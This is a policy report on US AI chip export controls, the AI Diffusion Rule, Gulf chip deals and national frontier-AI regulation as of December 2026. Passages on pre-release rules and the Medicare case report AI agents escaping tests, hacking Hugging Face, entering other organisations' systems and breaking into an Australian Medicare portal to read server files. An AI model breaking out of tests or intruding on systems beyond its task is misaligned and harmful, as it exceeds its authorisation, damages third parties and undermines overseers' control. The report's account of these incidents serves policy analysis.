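By late 2024, China was building more chip factories and developing its own tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with two main changes in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. It again set the limit as a ratio, 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of the memory stack's area. All the high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded this limit. The control also covered memory made abroad with American technology, so it applied to the South Korean producers as well as Micron. It targeted memory that Chinese designers such as Huawei would put in their own AI chips, and did not cover memory already inside a finished processor such as the H20.

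Companies had four weeks from the announcement, until 31 December, to comply. In 2023 BIS had defended acting quickly by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile tools and parts. Four weeks still left time for some last deliveries.

BIS also claimed authority over more foreign-made tools. A machine could now come under US law if it was made with American technology or contained a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. Depending on the type of machine, the new rules applied to sales to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to sales to particular factories on the Entity List. On the same day, BIS added 140 organisations to that list, most of them Chinese chip and equipment companies.

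It exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and left their governments to control the machines. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not exempt. The wider jurisdiction therefore gave other governments a reason to adopt their own controls, since their companies might otherwise need permission from Washington. It could also encourage manufacturers to remove American parts and technology from their products, although this is difficult because almost every chip depends on them.

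### January 2025: who checks the chip

A performance limit is useful only if someone can measure the performance. Nvidia publishes its specifications, but a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, may know only what its customer tells it, as a case at TSMC showed.

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had been barred from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC traced the design to orders from the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, stopped supplying the company and told the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, later estimated that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND put the figure at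 nearly 3 million. If these estimates are roughly right, Sophgo's orders gave Huawei more processors than it could easily have made in China.

BIS had tried to help foundries identify such orders in 2023 by making a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory a "red flag", a warning sign that a company has to investigate. But as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged, a chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance limit. A contract may prevent the foundry from analysing the customer's design, and the performance may not be obvious even from the full design. The customer can also send the dies to another company for packaging, which may combine them into a more powerful chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has two processor dies in one package.

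The new rule reversed the starting assumption. If a foundry makes a processor at about 16 nanometres or below, it must now treat it as a restricted AI chip wherever the customer is, unless one of these conditions applies:

- BIS has approved the designer.
- The designer counts as "authorised". Its headquarters must be in Taiwan or an allied country, it must have no parent in an arms-embargoed country, and it must give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. From 13 April 2026 the rule also required it to have applied for approval, and authorised status ended 180 days after the application.
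- The foundry, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is due to rise in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

BIS chose the manufacturing process and the number of transistors because they are easier to verify than performance. The foundry knows which process it uses and can confirm the transistor count with the packager. These measures are also cruder, since many processors that have nothing to do with AI are made at 16 nanometres or below, which is why the rule needs lists of trusted companies. A designer without approval could previously get its chip made by stating that it was below the limit, but under the new rule someone else must confirm this.

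### Are thresholds a good way to control chips?

The main advantage of a threshold is that a seller can calculate whether a product needs a licence, without having to predict what a Chinese customer will do with the chip or decide whether a university laboratory has military partners. Competing manufacturers face the same limit, and BIS can restrict the most powerful products without stopping the rest of the trade.

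The calculations have not always been so clear. One commenter complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and another that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". In its reply a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected the first complaint but accepted that the measure was ambiguous, which is one reason it wrote the TPP formula. The revised rule was confusing too, because BIS said in one reply that it was keeping the interconnect test, although the new definition left it out.

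Critics also object that every limit encourages chipmakers to design a product just below it. Nvidia did this, without breaking the rules, with the A800, the H800, the H20 and two smaller chips related to it, and even with a gaming card. It reduced the RTX 4090's TPP from about 5,280 to 4,710 and sold the new version in China as the 4090 D.

Defenders of the controls can reply that a threshold should work this way, provided it measures the right thing. The H800 lost a feature that engineers could partly do without, but the H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing power. A company would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100, along with the space, electricity and connections to run them. A fixed limit also becomes stricter as technology advances. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000, more than seven times the main threshold and 15 times the H20's figure.

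This reply is convincing for training, where processing power is usually the main constraint, but less so for inference. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The H20 has more memory than the original H100 and reads it faster, so it can do some of this work better despite its low TPP. The 2023 formula doesn't count memory. The thresholds also apply to each chip and don't limit how many a customer may buy, so they make a given amount of compute more expensive without capping it.

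Some commenters doubted that the limits would achieve their military purpose. One argued that China's weapons mostly use older, domestically made chips, and that China could eventually make better ones at a higher cost. BIS replied that the most advanced weapons and the supercomputers used to design them do need advanced chips. Another commenter said the controls had already helped Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS accepted that this could happen and said it had tried to restrict key products that China didn't yet make. Both sides could be right, because a control can delay a military programme and also create a market for domestic suppliers.

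BIS can respond to chips designed around a limit by changing the limit, but it has been slow to act. The A800 and H800 remained legal to sell until the 2023 revision. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the next day. Nvidia began selling the H20 in China a few months later. The government didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the requirement would also cover chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed.

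## 2021 to 2026: how national AI rules came to differ

While the US government was deciding who could buy AI chips, other governments and several US states were writing rules for the companies that use them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate products such as medical software and recruitment tools. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, EU legislators added duties for general-purpose models. China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. California passed a law with the same threshold eight months later, followed by New York and Illinois.

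### The rules as of December 2026

| Jurisdiction | What triggers a duty | Main duty | Who checks | Penalty | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; more duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation; above the threshold also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Anyone who supplies the EU market |
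| US federal | No binding duty specific to frontier developers | Voluntary accord and voluntary review before release | Auditors that the companies choose | None | None |
| California | Training above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No exemption for companies based elsewhere |
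| New York (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Models developed, deployed or operating in the state |
| Illinois | Developing or deploying a frontier model | Safety framework and a yearly outside audit | Independent auditors; state authorities | Civil penalties | Developers active in the state |
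| China | Offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing; labels on AI-generated content | Cyberspace Administration | Fines under other laws; suspension | Can have foreign services blocked |
| UK | No general AI duty | Existing law, such as data protection | Sector regulators; AI Security Institute by agreement | As in existing law | As in existing law |
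| South Korea | Supplying AI in Korea; safety duties from 10^26 FLOP | Labels; risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period | Conduct abroad that affects Korean users; large foreign firms need a local representative |
| Japan | Developing or using AI in business | Cooperation with government policy | Government may investigate and advise | None | No sanction |
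| India | Hosting synthetic content on a platform | Labels; fast removal of illegal content | IT ministry | Loss of immunity for users' content | Platforms that serve Indian users |
| Singapore | No general AI duty | Voluntary frameworks and testing; sector rules | Sector regulators | As in existing law | As in existing law |
| UAE | No general AI duty | Voluntary charter; data rules | Data regulators | As in existing law | As in existing law |

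Several of these countries have weak oversight of frontier developers. The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the world's most experienced model testers, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Japan's statute has no penalties. South Korea's maximum fine is about $20,000, which is very little for a frontier developer. India's IT ministry took a stricter approach in March 2024, when it told platforms to get permission before offering untested models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups objected.

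### How the compute thresholds work

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute as 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

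Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold and below California's. DeepSeek trained V3, a near-frontier model that uses 37 billion of its parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties.

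The EU set its compute threshold to capture the most advanced models of the time, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A model above the threshold is treated as having "systemic risk" unless the provider can show otherwise. *CHAPTER V*, an edition of the act by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that the total includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as for the main training run. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that, under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that distills a large model into a small one must also count the compute used for the large one.

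Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can designate an efficient model such as V3 if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the compute threshold. It can also change the threshold as technology advances. California's law relies on the FLOP count until the legislature amends it, and its revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties even if they train a very capable model.

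### What the EU can do to a foreign developer

The AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever developers trained them. According to the theory of the Brussels effect, rules designed this way are more likely to spread beyond the EU. The act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

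The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Zhang Ying wrote in Internet Law Review (2026) that more than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September a spokesman for the Commission said it could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By early December the Commission had not fined any of these providers or found a breach.

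Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed it that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains that companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

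### State laws, Chinese filing and the White House accord

California's law (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The state doesn't approve the framework or test the model, so a developer that promises less can comply more easily. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's law is similar, while Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

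China regulates public AI services before they launch. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must assess its security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration, which also tests the service. Companies prepare by following a technical standard, which calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and infringement of rights. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 services by March 2025. The process gives Chinese officials a power over release that no American official has, but the tests mostly cover what a chatbot tells the public, and much less whether it could carry out a cyberattack.

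The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

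- Technical controls on models during training and deployment, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal duty. It also doesn't appoint an auditor or prescribe how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to develop common standards among themselves. Two companies could therefore both honour the accord while their auditors check for different things.

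### What the rules require before release

A developer can use a new model internally, for example to write software or do research, for months before selling it. None of the laws in the table requires permission for this.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The act's preamble also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that keeps its best model to itself may therefore have no duties under the act. If the developer intends to sell the model in the EU, some duties begin before the model reaches the market. The developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that the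 model will reach the threshold, according to a recital that Hannes Snellman reproduces, and the Commission expects it to manage risks from the main training run onwards.

This question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the research exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and cites a Commission official who thinks the act can apply when a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic,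 OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The courts may have to decide whether the exemption rules out that argument.

California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials may learn of a danger this way, but the requirement gives them no power to stop it, and the summary can arrive after the company has started using the model. Illinois lists development itself as a trigger, but Zhang Ying observes that the main disclosure duties in both states still begin with deployment. China's rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The White House accord is unenforceable,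 but it covers training as well as deployment, so its wording covers internal models more clearly than the EU's binding law does.

### Have companies moved to escape the rules?

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or extend its enforcement abroad, and the companies can then leave the market. In *AI regulation* (2025), they argue that governments face a trade-off. Companies can exploit the gaps if governments let rules differ and tolerate evasion, but if every government insists on its own rules, companies have to build separate products and lose the savings of a global market.

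Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation, with some cooperation between countries that share interests. They say the Trump administration's deregulation in 2025 may encourage companies to move operations to the United States. To test whether companies do move, it helps to separate deployment (where a company offers a product) from development (where it trains models and employs researchers).

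There is plenty of evidence that companies delay deployment in the EU:

| Product | First release | EU release | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy regulator's questions |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | No specific rule named |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy and use of Europeans' data |
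| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific rule named |

All these products reached the EU before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so the delays are weak evidence of those duties' effect. When companies gave a reason for a delay, it was usually privacy or competition law. Companies gain from weaker rules, so they may also blame regulation for delays that have other causes. Still, several products reached Europeans two to eighteen months after they reached Americans.

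Some developers also exclude Europeans through their licences. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images as well as text, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Llama 4 had the same exclusion, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, and Huawei barred use of its openPangu models in the EU. These clauses may protect the developer from legal claims, but they don't stop anyone in Europe from downloading the files elsewhere.

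There is much less evidence that AI rules affect where companies develop AI. No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its research or training to another country because of AI safety rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later opened several offices there. When the German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, 16% said they were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. These were stated intentions about a draft law, and most of the companies were building applications, not frontier models.

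One reason may be that a developer that moves training abroad must still follow the AI Act if it sells its model in the EU. Most frontier developers were already in the United States or China, close to their staff, investors and chips, so Europe had few to lose. A public record of relocations leaves out projects that founders chose to start elsewhere, so European rules could have had some unmeasured effect on development.

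When copyright rules depend on where a model was trained, a company that trains abroad can be beyond their reach. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped the main training claim in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The case doesn't show that Stability AI chose the location to avoid British law. The AI Act tries to prevent this kind of gap by requiring every provider on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trains.

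### Does safety practice follow national rules?

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an index of developers' safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, it used published documents and a survey of the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling very advanced AI, governance, and information sharing. Eight outside experts graded the companies on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

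| Developer | Home country | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and UK | 2.08 | C |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | D |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | D− |

The three leaders are all American-owned, but xAI and Meta scored about the same as the Chinese companies. Anthropic's and Meta's scores are much further apart than Meta's and Alibaba's, even though Anthropic and Meta had the same federal government and similar legal duties. A developer's own choices seem to matter a great deal where the law requires little. Companies score higher for publishing their policies, so the index may underrate Chinese companies that deal with regulators privately. The Institute has acknowledged that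 Chinese firms have less need for self-regulation because the state already regulates them. All the scores date from before California's law took effect in January 2026.

The index leaves out Mistral, the best-known European developer. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave Mistral almost no points for risk management in October 2024, before the EU's duties applied.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, tests models instead of grading companies. In November 2025 it launched a monitoring platform with results for 50 models from 15 developers in the United States, China and the EU. The platform measures dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, as well as safeguards, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model's risk index rises with its capabilities and falls with better safeguards, so a cautious company can get a worse result than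 a careless one if its model is much more capable. This makes the platform a poor guide to how seriously each country's developers take safety. Over the year before the launch, the highest risk index rose in all four areas.

### The Medicare case

In June 2026 an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia had no AI safety law for frontier developers. Two months earlier, the Australian Government (2026) had told a Senate committee in its reply that existing laws were the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

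The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of a public product, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a health institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Without an account or password, it got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

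OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed a public address for security tips. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until 19 September. Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but its government had depended on OpenAI to discover the breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a hearing in October that it might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

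Australia could secure its own website and demand an explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise, while Altman declined to appear. Punishing the company was harder. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes, but the main offences depend on what a person intended or knew, and OpenAI said its model had taken actions the company did not intend. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any law, according to the Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026). Federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory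 AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Stronger reporting laws elsewhere might not have covered the case either. In California, a reportable incident generally has to involve death, injury or a heightened catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm such as damage to health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Reading some files on a statistics server would probably meet neither definition. Even where companies do report, regulators can receive incomplete information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Commission had learned of some agent incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

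On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach and announced a new AI safety regulator. One proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit by failing to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Prosecutors would not have to prove that the company intended the harm. The planned standards would also require rapid incident reporting, as well as security controls during development, which would cover an unreleased agent like this one. But the recommendations don't yet create a reporting duty or set a starting date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), and the government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

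The standards would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. That would give the regulator some influence over OpenAI, which has customers and an office there. A foreign developer with no Australian business could ignore a fine, and its agents could still reach any Australian website.

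## January 2025 to July 2026: from country quotas for chips to bargains with the Gulf states

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced quotas on the AI chips that most countries could buy. Its earlier controls had covered China and about 40 countries that might pass chips on to it. The new AI Diffusion Rule also covered friendly countries, because the Biden administration wanted to influence where companies trained frontier models. The Trump administration dropped the quotas in May 2025 and instead bargained with individual governments, above all the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

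### Three groups of countries

The text of the rule, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divides the world into three groups:

- Eighteen allies could import AI chips for their own companies without a licence. They were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK and ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden).
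- China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries, along with Macau, stayed under a presumption of denial.
- Everyone else went into a middle group with quotas. It included India, the Gulf states and 17 EU members. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025) pointed out that Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel were in it too.

Each middle-group country could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota came to 50,000 H100s, or about 22,000 of the newer B200s. BIS would presume approval up to the quota and refuse applications above it.

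A company could import chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without needing a licence or using up its country's quota. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House expected this exemption to cover the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities and hospitals.

American and allied cloud companies could apply for "universal" approved status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere without further licences. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 of them in the UAE, and 250,000 across the middle group.

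### An order for 60,000 H100s

If a Polish company had ordered 60,000 H100s, the order would have come to 948 million TPP, 158 million over Poland's quota. If nobody else in Poland had bought chips under licence, BIS would have approved about 50,000 and refused the other 10,000. Buying the rest under the small-order exemption would have taken almost six years, and splitting the order among subsidiaries would not have helped, because BIS counted these chips by ultimate parent company.

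There were still ways to get all 60,000:

- The Polish government could sign an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. This would double the quota to 100,000 H100s, leaving 40,000 for other Polish buyers.
- The company could apply for "national" approved status. From the second quarter of 2025 this allowed 949.5 million TPP, just enough for the order, outside Poland's quota. The allowance grew to about 320,000 H100s in 2027. In return, the company needed a yearly outside security audit, vetted staff, and guards or intrusion detection around the clock. It had to report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year and could not depend on advanced Chinese chips. The rule also called for an agreement between the two governments.
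- The company could rent. An American cloud provider with universal status could install 60,000 H100s in Poland if it owned the equivalent of at least 857,000 worldwide, because of the 7% limit. The Polish company would then own none of the hardware.

So a buyer in a middle-group country could get 60,000 H100s, but it had to accept American supervision, wait for its government to negotiate, or leave the chips under American control.

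### Limits on training and on model weights

The quota alone would not have kept frontier training out of the middle group. If chips run at about 40% of their peak speed, which is common in large training runs, 50,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in roughly two months. BIS therefore added controls on how the chips were used and on the models trained with them.

The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. By default, BIS would deny a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 allies. American and allied companies could still store their own weights in a middle-group country if the building met security standards. The rule also covered models trained abroad on hardware made with American technology, so exporting such a model from Poland, for example, would have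 required a licence.

The control exempted open weights and, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains, closed models less capable than the best open one. If someone had published a very capable open model, weaker closed models would have been exempt, even those trained with far more than 10^26 operations.

Approved companies also could not train a controlled model in a middle-group country, or rent out chips to a middle-group company for that purpose. They could fine-tune one there, using up to 25% of the computation of the original training, and sell access to finished models. A Polish laboratory, for example, could have used an American frontier model but could not have trained a competitor to it on an approved company's cloud.

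CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* interprets the scheme as an attempt to keep the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier. BIS never enforced the controls on model weights. The government has since applied an export control to only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in June 2026.

### The argument over the quotas

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries while American AI spread elsewhere. Chips are easier to inspect in trusted countries, and secure buildings make model weights harder to steal. Officials also hoped to discourage smuggling, since the quota would limit how many chips a middleman in a third country could buy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that the rule gave businesses worldwide a reason to adopt American security standards.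 Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure.

Nvidia attacked the rule the day it came out. Its vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it "sweeping overreach" and complained that its 200-plus pages were drafted in secret. He also argued that it would not improve security because it covered technology already found in gaming PCs, according to Global Times' *US chip giant Nvidia criticizes new US rule* (2025). This last objection is weak because the rule had a separate exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which covered gaming cards sold to almost every country outside the arms embargo.

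A better objection was that quotas would push buyers towards China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in February 2025 that middle-group countries would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure, and he compared the danger to China's earlier success in selling 5G networks. But China had little to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, most of which would stay in China. Even the full 200,000 would equal the quotas of a few countries at most. Smith's argument is stronger over a longer period, because a government that expects to hit an American quota in 2027 has a reason to start working with Chinese suppliers in 2025, even if their chips are scarce and worse.

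The EU objected because the rule split its single market, capping chip sales to some members, such as Poland, but not to others, such as Germany. Henna Virkkunen and the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Officials in Poland and Switzerland complained too. Supporters could reply that few middle-group countries were likely to need their full quota of 50,000 H100s by 2027, and that an agreement with Washington would double it. But if the quota would rarely limit purchases in Poland, the United States gained little from imposing it there and still offended an ally.

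To run the system, BIS would also have had to track a running total for every middle-group country, separate quarterly limits for each approved national company, and worldwide percentages for each cloud company. Chip licences would usually have lasted a year, and applicants would have had to attach a purchase order, so officials would have seen the same buyers repeatedly. The approved-company scheme would have shifted some of this work to outside auditors. Anthropic, which supported the rule, asked in April 2025 for more enforcement money and a lower limit for small orders, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones.

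### The end of the quotas

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement, and Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that it might become part of tariff negotiations. The quotas remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally rescinded them in November 2026.

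BIS went back to enforcing its older licence requirement, which did not cover Poland, so the company near Warsaw could now import 60,000 H100s without a US licence. The UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed American permission for every large purchase. They had a great deal of money, cheap energy and land, and the Trump administration was willing to bargain.

### Microsoft and G42

The first of these bargains predates the quotas. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, alleging links with Chinese military companies. G42 denied the links. It had already begun removing Huawei equipment from its systems, and its investment arm soon sold its Chinese holdings.

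In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Smith joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an assurance agreement they had worked out with both governments, covering security, customer checks and compliance with US trade law. Its full text is not public. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts.

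Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the UAE under Biden-era licences, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400. Measured by TPP, the total is equivalent to about 26,000 H100s, roughly half of what the quota would have allowed the UAE. Microsoft runs these chips itself, so the US government can give orders to the company as well as set conditions on the chips.

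### The Abu Dhabi campus

On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That is over two and a half times the computing capacity OpenAI had worldwide at the end of 2025. G42 is building the campus, and the Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centres. The first large project, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to run, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026.

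Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The governments did not publish this figure. If it was right, G42 alone could have received up to 100,000 chips a year, while the abandoned rule would have allowed the whole country about 22,000 B200s over three years.

The UAE made two main promises: to align its national security rules with American ones, including protections against diversion, and to match its own AI build-out with investment in American data centres. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* links later approvals to the investment promise. The UAE made that promise in exchange for access, and it does not affect the security of chips in Abu Dhabi.

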